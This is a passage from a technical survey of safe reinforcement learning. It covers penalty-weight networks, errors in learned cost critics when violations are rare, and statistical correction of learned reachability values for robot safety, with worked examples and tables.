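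The remedy from 2026, ALaM, has two parts. It adds a penalty proportional to the square of the violation, and it changes how the network learns. Let $F(s)$ be the expected discounted cost from state $s$ minus the limit, and let $\rho$ be the strength of the added penalty. The policy then behaves as if the weight in each state were

$$\max\{0,\; \lambda(s) + \rho\,F(s)\}.$$

For example, if $\lambda$ is 1, $\rho$ is 2 and the cost is 0.3 above the limit, the effective weight is 1.6. If the policy improves until the cost is 0.1 below the limit, the effective weight drops to 0.8 before the network has changed. The algorithm raises $\rho$ by 1 percent whenever violations remain too large, up to a maximum of 5.

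The same expression provides the target for the multiplier network. Once every 200 policy updates, the algorithm computes the effective weight for a batch of states and trains the network to match it, taking five small steps to reduce the squared error. The first step moves the network in the same direction as the usual update, except where the floor at zero applies, so any benefit should come mainly from taking several steps towards a target.

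Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights converge to optimal ones and that any policy training converges to is the best one that meets the constraints. The proof assumes that the networks can represent every function exactly, that each round of training finds the best policy for the current weights, and that reward is concave in the policy and cost is convex. Neural network policies seldom satisfy these conditions.

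The robot example shows why the last condition matters. Suppose the robot must always take the same route from the junction. Only the detour meets the limit of 0.1, but its risk is 0.01, so an ordinary multiplier falls until the ledge becomes the better choice. The ledge exceeds the limit, so the multiplier rises again, and it keeps swinging around 1.63 however small the steps. A squared penalty with $\rho$ above 62 can stop the swings, but the multiplier can then settle at zero, which wrongly suggests that meeting the limit at the junction sacrifices no reward.

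Two details of the theorem restrict its use in diagnosis. It assumes that finite optimal weights exist, but they do not if the limit is impossible to meet from some region of constrained states. The proof therefore covers zero and finite weights but not the infinite weights that are supposed to identify such states. The weights also converge only weakly, which means that their averages over a region approach the right values but the weight at any single state may not.

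The experiments are more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues compared ALaM with seven other methods on eight simulated tasks, with five training runs each. Averaged over the tasks, ALaM had the best combination of high reward and low cost. FAC, rebuilt on the same underlying algorithm, swung widely during training and became too cautious on the harder tasks. When the researchers kept the squared penalty but returned to the usual network update, the swings increased and reward and safety got worse.

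They also published maps of the weights at different speeds. In a task with obstacles, ALaM gives high weights to the obstacles and low weights to open areas. As speed increases, the high weights spread outwards, since a faster robot needs more room to brake. FAC's weights become high almost everywhere at high speeds. ALaM's maps remain sensible even at speeds the agent rarely reached in training, which suggests that the network learned something general about the motion.

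But the maps do not match the theoretical interpretation. Every state inside an obstacle has a cost of at least 1, so no policy starting there can meet the limit of 0.1. In theory, the weights for these states should therefore grow forever at every speed. In the maps, they are lower at higher speeds, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the robot needing less time to leave the obstacle. The weight evidently reflects how far the cost exceeds the limit and how long the excess has been accumulating, which makes the map useful for ranking dangers. Zhang and colleagues call the weights well calibrated, but they do not compare them with measured violation rates or with the minimum risk.

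### A large weight in a half-trained agent

The updates depend on the risk of the current policy, so you can't tell from a weight whether a state is impossible or the policy just handles it badly. Suppose a half-trained robot always takes the ledge. Its risk is 0.2 at both the junction and the ledge, so with a limit of 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, both weights grow by 0.01 per update. After just over 200 updates, both exceed FAC's cut-off of 2. Yet only the ledge is impossible, because the robot could always have taken the detour from the junction.

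A large step size can produce the same weight much faster. At a step size of 20, a single update raises the junction's weight from 0 to 2. If the robot then switches to the detour, the next update lowers the weight to 0.2. The junction can therefore look impossible to make safe if the engineer checks the weight after the first update, but not after the second.

Researchers try to avoid both problems by making the multiplier network learn more slowly than the policy. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that a slow network captures the overall pattern of which states the policy can keep safe. The proof in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) assumes that the policy has already converged each time the penalty weights change. But the policy converges only to a local optimum, which no small change can improve, and a very different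 policy might still be safer. The paper's method also caps the weights, so a state that cannot be kept safe can get the same maximum weight as one that can be kept safe only by giving up a lot of reward.

An engineer can separate the causes by recording the weight throughout training and then running tests from the state in question. The most informative test uses a safety-only policy, which is trained to minimise cost and ignore the reward. The expected pattern is as follows.

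| Cause of the large weight | Weight as training continues | Learned policy from this state | Safety-only policy from this state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy can meet the limit | Keeps rising | Over the limit | Over the limit |
| The policy has not learned yet | Rises, then falls or settles | Over the limit | Within the limit |
| The step size is too big | Swings | Alternates, or is too cautious | Within the limit |
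| Safety is possible but expensive | Settles | At the limit | Within the limit |

For the robot, 100 rollouts of the safety-only policy from each state would be enough. The limit allows 10 falls, and there would be about one from the junction and about 20 from the ledge. The junction's large weight therefore does not mean that the limit is impossible to meet there. To check whether the step size is responsible, the engineer can retrain with a smaller one and see whether the swings shrink.

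The result on the ledge is less conclusive, because the safety-only policy, like any reference policy, may be poorly trained. Recovery RL already includes a separate policy for getting out of danger, which could be used in this test. However, Zhang and colleagues found in a 2022 comparison that errors in Recovery RL's risk estimates were the main limit on its performance.

In simple tasks, physics can show which states are unavoidably unsafe. Ma and colleagues describe a car that brakes at up to 5 metres per second squared in front of an obstacle, so at 20 metres per second it needs 40 metres to stop. They ran a policy trained with a single multiplier from each point on a grid of 100 distances and 100 speeds, and the region where it avoided a collision matched the true boundary poorly. They did not report the same test for the multiplier network. That test would directly check whether the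 network's weights identify unsafe states, because at 20 metres per second a weight above the cut-off at 45 metres would be a false alarm and a weight of zero at 35 metres would be a missed danger.

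## How learned risk estimates go wrong when violations are rare

A Lagrange multiplier rises or falls with the policy's estimated cost, which in large tasks usually comes from a cost critic. Suppose the limit is 25, the true cost is 27 and the critic's estimate is 24. The training algorithm then lowers the multiplier when it should raise it. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that errors in reward estimates matter less, because a policy can still improve if the estimates rank the actions correctly. A cost estimate has to be accurate in absolute terms because the algorithm compares it with a fixed limit. It also has to be accurate in absolute terms when an engineer reads the critic's output as a risk map.

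### Learning from the next estimate

One way to train a cost critic is to wait until each run ends and label its states with what happened. This is Monte Carlo estimation. Most cost critics instead use temporal-difference (TD) learning, which moves each estimate towards the estimate for the next state. The training data consist of single steps, each with a state $s$, an action $a$ and a next state $s'$. For each step, the algorithm computes a target

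$$y = c(s) + (1 - c(s))\,\gamma\,Q(s',a'),$$

where $Q$ is the critic's current estimate and $a'$ is the action the policy would take in $s'$. It then moves $Q(s,a)$ part of the way towards $y$.

Suppose a robot always walks down a corridor that ends in a drop, and the critic's estimates all start at 0. Suppose also that each update moves an estimate all the way to its target, with a discount factor of 0.99. The first run changes only the estimate for the fall, to 1. The second run raises the estimate one step before the fall to 0.99, and the third raises the one before that to about 0.98. The estimate 100 steps before the fall therefore stays at 0 until another 100 runs have passed. Algorithms speed this up by storing past steps in a replay buffer and reusing them many times, but they still need a recorded violation to start from, because all the other targets are discounted copies of the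 critic's own estimates.

TD learning helps because its targets vary less than the outcomes of whole runs. *C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) uses it in a planner that simulates many sequences of actions before each move. In the main test, a rover crosses a grid to collect valuable rocks and may use its sensor only a limited number of times. An earlier planner estimated costs by averaging simulated runs, and its costs varied greatly between episodes. C-MCTS trains a critic in advance and discards plans whose predicted cost exceeds the limit. On a grid with eight rocks, it earned a reward of 11.0 with 1,024 planning iterations, while the earlier planner earned 9.8 with about a million. C-MCTS also exceeded the cost limit less often. Lower variance explains only part of the improvement, because the earlier planner also had to tune a multiplier during each search.

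### The safety paradox

As a policy gets better at avoiding violations, fewer of them enter the critic's training data. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* that this makes the critic less accurate, which makes the policy less safe. They call this the safety paradox.

Their measure is the constraint decay function,

$$F(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N}\big],$$

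where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation, or infinity if there is none. The TD rule above learns this quantity for a state and action, and it is the same discounted score that Thananjeyan and colleagues use in Recovery RL. At a discount factor of 0.99, a certain violation 100 steps away scores 0.37, and so does a 37 percent chance of a violation on the next step. A score of zero means that the state is feasible by the given policy.

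For their proof, Yang and colleagues use the simpler Monte Carlo estimate, which averages $\gamma^N$ over $K$ runs from the same state. If $N$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected error, as a fraction of the true value, is at most

$$\frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma}{\sqrt{K}} + \frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\sigma^2}{\gamma^{\mu}}.$$

The table evaluates this limit for two invented policies, with a discount factor of 0.99 and 100 runs.

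| Policy | Mean steps to violation | Standard deviation | First term | Second term | Limit on relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less safe | 50 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Safer | 150 | 60 | 0.06 | 1.64 | 1.70 |

The upper limit on the error rises from 9 percent of the true value to 170 percent, but the error itself need not rise with it. The limit's second term doesn't depend on $K$, so the limit for the safer policy stays above 1.64 however many runs the tester adds, even though the average of enough runs converges to the true value. If the number of steps roughly follows a bell curve, 100 runs give a standard error of about 2 percent for the first policy and 7 percent for the second. The error then grows by a factor of about three, while the limit grows by a factor of nearly twenty.

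A second theorem states that, under certain conditions, a safer policy has a larger $\sigma$. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that starts $L$ steps from a hazard and at each step moves towards it with probability $p$ and otherwise away from it. The mean number of steps to the hazard is $L/(2p-1)$, and the variance is $4p(1-p)L/(2p-1)^3$. (Their appendix has $L^2$ in the variance instead of $L$, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) For $L = 10$, the agent takes 12.5 steps on average with a standard deviation of 2.7 when $p = 0.9$, and 50 steps with a standard deviation of 35 when $p = 0.6$.

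Both theorems apply only to states from which the policy is certain to violate the constraint eventually. This excludes the ledge in the walking-robot example, where four out of five runs never end in a fall, and the agent above if $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.4$, only 1.7 percent of the agent's runs reach the hazard. A good policy should have few states from which a violation is certain, so the theorems don't cover many of the states that matter most.

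With 100 rollouts from a state, the standard error of the estimated risk is 0.04 when the true risk is 0.2 (20 percent of the true value) and about 0.01 when the true risk is 0.01 (about 100 percent). Rare violations are therefore a serious problem when someone needs to tell a risk of 0.01 from zero, but a much smaller one when they only need to know whether the risk is below 0.1.

### A second policy that seeks violations

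Yang and colleagues tested the idea on 14 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a newer suite of simulated tasks in the style of Safety Gym. They started from FPI, which maximises reward where the critic's score is at most 0.1 and minimises the score everywhere else. The cut-off is above zero because a network's output is seldom exactly zero. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.97 for costs, so a state scores below 0.1 and counts as feasible even if a violation is certain to happen, as long as it is 76 or more steps away.

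In the final tenth of training with FPI, violating samples made up less than 1 percent of the replay buffer in nearly all the tasks. Each network update uses 256 samples, so on average fewer than three of them contained a violation. Some methods replay informative samples more often, but this helps little if the buffer contains hardly any violations.

The remedy, feasible dual policy iteration (FDPI), trains a second policy to maximise its own discounted risk. When more than 95 percent of recent states score as feasible, this policy collects half of the new samples, and the total number of samples stays the same. In recorded runs, the learned policy steers around the hazards, while the second policy follows a similar route but passes through them. FDPI is meant for training in simulation, where the extra violations do no damage.

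The second policy reaches dangerous states more often than the learned policy does, so FDPI corrects for this with importance weights, as testers do when they search for rare failures. For each action that led to a sample, FDPI divides the learned policy's probability of taking that action by the second policy's. The product of these ratios is the sample's weight.

A weight that is the product of many ratios can shrink to almost nothing. FDPI therefore limits the KL divergence between the policies, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ, to 5. This limit is loose, because at a divergence of 5 the weight would typically shrink about 150-fold at every step. Samples from late in a run can have more than a negligible weight only if the policies are much closer in practice. When Yang and colleagues raised the limit to 10, the average cost over eight tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.060,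 on a scale where an agent trained by the standard method PPO scores 1.

### Did the critic improve?

FDPI's buffer contained about ten times as many violating samples as FPI's in most tasks. Yang and colleagues compared the two critics on 100,000 states in each of four tasks, where a robot had to reach a goal or push a box among hazards. FDPI's errors clustered tightly around zero, while FPI's were more spread out.

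This is good evidence that more violations go together with a better critic, but it is less direct evidence for the paradox, because it compares two algorithms at the end of training and doesn't show one critic getting worse as its policy gets safer. The two policies also visit different states. The true values come from recorded runs, and a single run shows one outcome instead of the average. Even a perfect critic would therefore show some error where the outcome depends on chance, especially for a policy with more close calls.

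The next table shows how the finished policies performed on five of the tasks, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Unsafe steps per episode, FPI | Unsafe steps per episode, FDPI | Reward, FPI | Reward, FDPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 0.61 | 0.09 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
| PointPush | 0.78 | 0.44 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2,809 | 2,832 |
| Walker2d | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2,787 | 2,620 |
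| Humanoid | 0.09 | 0.01 | 5,351 | 5,270 |

On PointGoal, the second policy removed about 85 percent of the unsafe steps with little loss of reward. On PointPush, results varied so much between training runs that the difference in cost may be due to chance. Averaged over all 14 tasks, FDPI had the lowest cost of the nine algorithms tested, and FDPI and FPI nearly tied for the highest reward. FPI's cost kept spiking late in training, as one would expect if its critic were losing accuracy.

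Learned critics do not always prevent a policy from reaching zero violations. On HalfCheetah, FPI reached zero, to two decimal places, without help from a second policy. The constraint in that task is a speed limit, so a critic probably needs to predict only a few steps ahead.

Too many violations in the data can also make results worse. Yang and colleagues varied the share of feasible states at which the second policy starts to collect data. Lowering it from 95 to 90 percent reduced the average cost from 0.003 to 0.001, but lowering it to 50 percent raised the cost to 0.020. They suggest that at 50 percent the data differed too much from what the learned policy encounters.

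### Why policies favour underestimated costs

A critic's risk estimates can also be too low because of how the policy uses them. Training the policy to choose actions with a low estimated cost favours actions whose cost the critic happens to underestimate. Even if the critic's errors average zero over all actions, its estimates for the chosen actions therefore tend to be too low. Picking the lower of two noisy risk estimates had the same effect in the robot example.

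TD learning can then multiply the error, because an estimate that is too low becomes the target for the previous state. If every target adds an error of −0.02 and the discount factor is 0.99, the errors can build up to −2. This applies to critics that predict the expected total cost, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments. The problem is worse for off-policy methods, which start with larger errors because they reuse data from earlier policies.

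Wu and colleagues tested the accuracy of the critic's cost estimates in a version of soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier. At intervals during training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared its average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. On both example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy often exceeded the cost limit.

In online training, where the agent keeps collecting data, an underestimate of risk can be corrected when the policy takes the risky action, a violation follows, and the critic's estimate rises. Parthasarathy and colleagues rely on this to argue that C-MCTS eventually meets its cost limit. An overestimate can last longer because the policy avoids the action and so collects no data to correct it.

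*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar effect with penalties and reward estimates. An agent had to cross an island without stepping into water. After early penalties, its value estimates became low for risky and safe states alike, and it moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start. An agent that also received its distance to the water learned to cross. A high risk score in an area that the policy no longer visits may therefore be left over from early training.

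### Raising the estimates on purpose

Wu and colleagues counter underestimation by training several cost critics on the same data, starting from different random weights. Instead of their average estimate, the policy uses an upper confidence bound:

$$Q_{\text{UCB}} = \text{mean} + k \times \text{standard deviation}.$$

For example, if five critics estimate the cost of an action at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 1.4. With $k = 2$, the bound is 12.8, and with $k = 0.5$ it is 10.7. The policy then avoids actions on which the critics disagree.

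The bound mostly overestimated the true cost. Without it ($k = 0$), violations were much more common, and on two tasks the policy never learned to stay within the limit. Large values of $k$ reduced the reward. The full method, CAL, also adds a squared penalty like the one in ALaM, which steadies the policy. The new data then come from a smaller set of states, so the critics' estimates differ less and the bound moves closer to the true cost.

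Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a commercial advertising platform, where a program bids for advertising slots and must reach each advertiser's target return. In the last of four weeks, CAL missed the target in 17.3 percent of cases, compared with 19.5 to 23.1 percent for four other methods, and brought in more than twice as much in payments. This is a useful improvement, but violations were still not rare, even with a cautious cost estimate.

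The bound is least reliable where violations are rarest. On PointButton2, a task with sparse costs, it did not overestimate the cost early in training, which Wu and colleagues attribute to sparse costs being harder to learn. If the data contain no violations near a hazard, all the critics may learn a cost close to zero there. Their standard deviation is then also close to zero, so the bound adds almost nothing to the estimated cost. Agreement between critics is therefore evidence that a state is safe only if the data include violations from similar states.

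Ignoring risk predictions when the critics disagree can make a planner less safe. If the critics' predictions for an action have a standard deviation above a threshold, C-MCTS ignores them and still lets the planner consider the action. With a strict threshold of 0.1, it ignored most predictions and exceeded its cost limit, but with a threshold of 0.5 it stayed within the limit.

Underestimation is harder to fix in offline training, where the agent has only a fixed dataset and can't try new actions. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, combine a deliberately pessimistic cost critic with a penalty that keeps the policy close to the one that produced the data. They prove a bound on how much the new policy's cost can exceed the old one's, but it is very loose. At a discount factor of 0.99, with a cost of at most 1 per step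 and a KL divergence of 0.01, the bound allows an excess of roughly 1,400, although the discounted total can never exceed 100.

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises the critic's output for actions that are known to be unsafe and for actions unlike anything in the dataset. Training requires the critic's average output over these actions to stay above a chosen threshold. This makes the policy less likely to choose them, but it also makes the critic a poor diagnostic tool, because a high score can mean either that an action is dangerous or that it is unlike anything in the dataset.

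More recent methods try to limit the distortion. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) adds an extra cost based on the agent's memory of high-cost regions. It estimates the critic's bias after each update and increases the extra cost if the critic's estimate is still too low. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li and Kooij (2026) use critics that predict a range of possible total costs instead of the average, and discard part of that range to stabilize learning.

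An engineer who inherits one of these critics needs to know how much its designers raised the risk estimates. When there are several critics, reporting the average and standard deviation of their estimates separately is more informative than combining them into one bound.

### Whose risk the estimate describes

Even an accurate estimate can describe the wrong policy. Mani and colleagues train a steps-to-cost model, which predicts from a state how many steps remain until the next unsafe state. It outputs a probability for each range of steps. In the Safety Gym tasks, the ranges are four steps wide and extend to 80 steps. After each run, the software labels every state with the number of steps remaining before an unsafe state, or with the maximum if the run had none. The agent receives the model's output along with its usual observations.

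Mani and colleagues trained the model on data from many versions of the policy so that it would cover more states and change less abruptly as the policy changes. The model works well as a training aid. Adding it to CPO raised the reward on a navigation task from 6.3 to 11.6 and lowered the cost slightly, from 1.61 to 1.49 per hundred steps. In a task where a robot hand turns a pen, the number of drops during training fell from 6,667 to 4,797. A model trained only on the current policy's runs helped less.

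However, the model can badly misestimate the current policy's risk. Suppose the buffer holds 1,000 runs through junction B in the robot example. In 800 of them, earlier versions of the policy took the detour, and in the other 200, the current version took the ledge. About 48 of these runs end in a fall, so the model's estimate is about 0.05, but the current policy's risk is 0.2. If instead the earlier versions took the ledge and the current one takes the detour, the model's estimate is 0.16 and the true risk is 0.01. Neither estimate equals the policy risk or the minimum risk, so neither can be used to calculate the avoidable risk, which is the difference between those two.

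Mani and colleagues discard the oldest runs from their buffer first, because old data eventually become irrelevant to the current policy. A smaller buffer makes the estimate more current but leaves fewer violations to learn from. They also acknowledge that the model misses distant dangers. For example, a long single-lane track that leads to a hazard looks safe at its entrance if the hazard is beyond the model's range.

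TD learning can use old data without this problem if it takes the next action $a'$ from the current policy, as FDPI does. A step recorded by an earlier version of the policy still shows where an action leads, and the target adds the current policy's estimated risk from there. The critic in C-MCTS instead learns by SARSA, a variant that normally uses the recorded next action. Parthasarathy and colleagues acknowledge that their mixed data include costs that are too high or too low for the final policy, and they rely on several critics and newer data to outweigh the errors. When they trained the critic on data from a planner with a shorter horizon, it learned the costs of a poorer policy, and the deployed planner exceeded its limit.

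Another option is to give the model the version of the policy that produced each run as an input, as Uesato and colleagues do with their failure predictor. Even then, only fresh runs of the current policy can show whether it fails in new ways.

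## Correcting a learned safety value with test runs

New runs of the current policy can also correct a learned safety score, because they show how safe a state can look by that score and still lead to a violation. Researchers have developed this correction for the reachability value, which measures the closest a run comes to a violation. The value comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that identifies the states from which a system can stay safe.

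### The closest approach to a violation

Suppose a warehouse robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a shelf. Its margin $m(s)$ is its distance from the shelf minus 0.5 metres, so a negative margin is a violation. The reachability value $M(s)$ is the lowest margin from state $s$ to the end of the run. Unlike policy risk, it is higher in safer states. Without randomness, it satisfies

$$M(s) = \min\{m(s),\; M(s')\},$$

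where $s'$ is the next state, because the lowest margin comes either now or later. For the safest policy, the equation becomes

$$M_{\max}(s) = \min\{m(s),\; \max_a M_{\max}(s')\},$$

the form that *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters for robots, uses. A state is feasible by the given policy if $M(s)$ is at least zero, and by some policy if $M_{\max}(s)$ is.

The next table applies the first equation to a run of four steps, working backwards from the last.

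| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from shelf (m) | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Margin (m) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Reachability value (m) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Future cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total cost is 0, the same as for a robot that never goes near the shelf, but the reachability value shows the near miss. If the robot came 0.2 metres closer at step 3, the value at the first three steps would drop to −0.1 and the total cost would rise to 1. If it stayed there for ten steps, the cost would be 10 and the value would still be −0.1. The reachability value measures how bad the worst moment is, but not how long the violation lasts.

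Every step has a margin, so a critic for this value can learn even when violations are rare.

Random outcomes are harder to handle. Suppose the walking robot's lowest margin is 0.5 when it crosses the ledge safely and −0.5 when it falls. If it falls in one crossing out of five, the average is 0.3, which looks safe. Reachability theory usually assumes the worst case instead, which gives −0.5 for both the ledge and the detour, even though the detour's risk is only 0.01.

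*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper, assumes an environment without randomness. Its method maximises reward while keeping the reachability value at zero or above in every starting state where some policy can do so. A multiplier network enforces this constraint. In one test, a simulated drone had to stay between 0.5 and 1.5 metres high while following a circle that went beyond those limits. The trained policy never broke the limits and followed the circle almost as well as the limits allowed. The learned feasible region correctly excluded states in which the drone was near a limit and moving towards it.

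### Learned values against a known answer

The double integrator, in which a controller sets the acceleration of a point moving along a line, is simple enough to check learned values exactly. Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, used a version in which the point must stay between −1 and 1 and can accelerate by at most 1 in either direction. At speed $v$, the point needs a distance of $v^2/2$ to stop. If it is at 0.5 and moving outwards at speed 1, it can stop exactly at the edge. At speed 1.2 it overshoots by at least 0.22, so the best reachability value there is −0.22, although the current margin is 0.5.

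Chen and colleagues trained safety critics by three rules on the same kind of data, which came from a random policy:

- The reachability rule uses the recursion above with a discount factor.
- The SQRL rule, from *Learning to be Safe*, predicts the discounted probability of a violation.
- The conservative rule does the same but deliberately raises the estimated risk.

They scored each critic by its AUROC, the chance that the critic ranks a random safe state as safer than a random unsafe one. A perfect critic scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

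The reachability critic scored close to 1, with little variation over five training runs. SQRL found most of the safe region, but its accuracy depended heavily on the cut-off between safe and unsafe. As with FPI, any cut-off above zero can make distant dangers count as safe.

The conservative critic understated safety, as its designers intended, and had a lower AUROC than SQRL. Lowering every score by the same amount would not change the AUROC, so the understatement must have been uneven. Chen and colleagues observed that it seemed to vary with how steeply the safety value changes from state to state. On a second task, in which a car moving at constant speed has to reach a circle, SQRL did worse and the reachability critic again had an AUROC close to 1.

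The reachability critic did not learn correct values outside the safe region because runs ended at a violation, so the data covered that region poorly. The critic could still separate safe states from unsafe ones, but its scores did not indicate how bad an unsafe state was.

Discounting can also make the reachability value overstate safety. The discounted recursion is

$$M(s) = (1-\gamma)\,m(s) + \gamma\min\{m(s),\; M(s')\}.$$

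If the robot's margins are 2.0, 0.5 and −0.1 and then rise again, a discount factor of 0.9 gives safety values of about 0.16, −0.04 and −0.1. The first state looks safe, although the run violates the limit two steps later. In their racing experiments, Chen and colleagues raised the discount factor from 0.85 to 1 during training, which removes this error.

The comparison favoured the reachability rule in one respect, because its critic received distances while the others received only a yes-or-no signal for failure. All three critics also used the exact safest action, which engineers know only for solved tasks. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* partly addresses this limitation with a test on its own double integrator, where the policy was also learned. The learned feasible region closely matched the largest possible one.

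Both tests involve very few state variables. On the harder Safety Gym tasks, Chen and colleagues' method had far fewer violations than the baselines but still had some, which they attribute to errors in the network. These tasks have no exact answer that would show where the errors are.

### A cut-off from failed runs

Exact methods store the reachability value on a grid. With 101 points per variable, the grid has about a million points for one car described by its position and heading, and about $10^{18}$ for three cars. DeepReach, a program from 2021, instead trains a network to satisfy the reachability equation. The network also defines a safety policy, which steers towards states with higher values.

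Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, correct the network using simulated runs of the safety policy. They run the policy from sampled states and set the cut-off $\delta$ to the highest learned value among the states whose runs ended in a violation. They then treat only states with learned values above $\delta$ as safe.

Here are five invented states.

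| State | Learned value | Lowest margin in the test run | Trusted after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | No |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.15 | No |
| 5 | −0.2 | −0.4 | No |

The network classifies the first four states as safe, but the run from state 3 fails, so $\delta$ is 0.3. The correction also excludes state 4, even though its run was safe, because its learned value is lower than state 3's. If the run from state 3 had been safe, $\delta$ would have been −0.2. A negative cut-off means the network underestimated safety, so the correction enlarges the trusted region.

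A few samples may miss the worst error, so Lin and Bansal repeat the test with a fresh batch of states from above the cut-off. If any run fails, they raise the cut-off and draw another batch. They stop when a whole batch passes, which usually takes three or four rounds. If each batch contains at least

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + 1\Big)$$

states, then with confidence $1-\beta$ at most a share $\epsilon$ of the trusted region is unsafe. Lin and Bansal chose $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\beta = 10^{-16}$, which requires 75,683 runs per batch. Extra confidence is cheap, since settling for 95 percent would still require about 8,000 runs. A smaller unsafe share is expensive, because halving $\epsilon$ doubles the number of runs.

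### How much of the safe region survives

Lin and Bansal tested the correction on simulated cars and a rocket, then checked most of the results with a million new samples.

| System | State variables | Claimed safe region lost | Unsafe states per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car avoiding an obstacle, barely trained network | 3 | Not reported | 3 |
| Car avoiding an obstacle, well-trained network | 3 | 0% | 32 |
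| Car reaching a target | 3 | 10% | Not reported |
| Three cars avoiding one another | 9 | 26% | 5 |
| Rocket reaching a landing zone | 6 | Not reported | 5 |

The guarantee allows 1,000 unsafe states per million, and the results were much better than that because of the stopping rule. A batch of 75,683 runs seldom finishes without a failure unless the unsafe share is well below that limit.

Lin and Bansal suggest that the loss was larger with three cars because networks are less accurate in tasks with more variables. The loss also differed by 10 percentage points between the two well-trained networks for a single car, so the type of task matters too.

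The barely trained network shows the main weakness of a single cut-off. Most of its errors occurred near one heading, but they raised $\delta$ for every heading to 0.37 metres, which is more than the obstacle's 0.25-metre radius. As a result, the correction removed large areas where the network had been almost right.

Using separate cut-offs for different regions reduces this loss. In the invented example, suppose states 1 and 3 are in a narrow aisle and the other three are in an open hall. The aisle keeps its cut-off of 0.3, but the hall's drops to −0.2, so state 4 is trusted again. Choosing the regions is the hard part. Lin and Bansal trained a second network on a million test runs to predict each state's lowest margin, sorted the states into ten groups by this prediction, and corrected each group separately. The trusted volume grew by 35 percent. Each group needs its own batches, so ten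 groups require about 757,000 runs per round.

### Later versions

A single failing state can also remove a lot of the trusted region. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023), Lin and Bansal therefore allow some failures. They fix a cut-off, sample $N$ states above it and count the failures $k$. With confidence $1-\beta$, the unsafe share is at most $\epsilon$ if

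$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures if the unsafe share were exactly $\epsilon$. With no failures, about 36,800 runs now give the guarantee that previously required 75,683. In the task with three cars, 731 failures in about 3.7 million runs give 90 percent confidence that at most 0.021 percent of the region is unsafe.

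Accepting a few failures can make the trusted volume much larger. When Lin and Bansal raised the permitted unsafe share for the three cars from 0.001 to 0.026 percent, it grew from 0.56 to 0.81. They derived the formula from scenario optimisation, which replaces a requirement on all possible cases with one on a random sample. Conformal prediction, which uses errors on test cases to bound the error on a new case, gives the same result.

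They also used test runs to retrain the network, giving overcautious errors a thousandth of the usual weight so that training concentrated on states the network had rated as too safe. With the unsafe share limited to 0.01 percent, retraining raised the trusted volume for the rocket from 0.334 to 0.366. When they added no-go zones, the original network had no region that met the limit, while the retrained one had a trusted volume of 0.19.

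*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) applies conformal prediction to the difference between a state's learned value and the safety the policy actually achieves from that state. *ConDR* (2026) trains the network to underestimate safety when it is wrong, so that it rates fewer unsafe states as safe.

Searching for the best cut-off creates a statistical problem, because one of many candidates may pass by luck. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026), in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, point out that earlier guarantees cover one cut-off at a time. Their method tests a family of cut-offs together and gives a guarantee for all of them. The problem is negligible if $\beta$, the limit on the chance of a false guarantee for one cut-off, is $10^{-16}$, because searching 1,000 cut-offs fixed in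 advance would raise that chance to at most $10^{-13}$. At a $\beta$ of 0.001, the same search could make the guarantee worthless, because the limit would rise to 1.

In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) recover safe states that a cautious overall test has excluded. When a simulated racing drone leaves the trusted region, their software finds the nearest point on the region's edge and samples states in a ball around it. If a run from any of these states fails, the software shrinks the ball to exclude the failure and tests a fresh batch. The learned policy keeps control inside a ball that passes, and a conventional planner takes over elsewhere. Safe overtaking succeeded more often with this method than with the baselines. Smith and colleagues treat only the final batch as a test because they used the earlier ones to choose the ball. They leave a guarantee for the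 whole procedure to future work.

### What the guarantee covers

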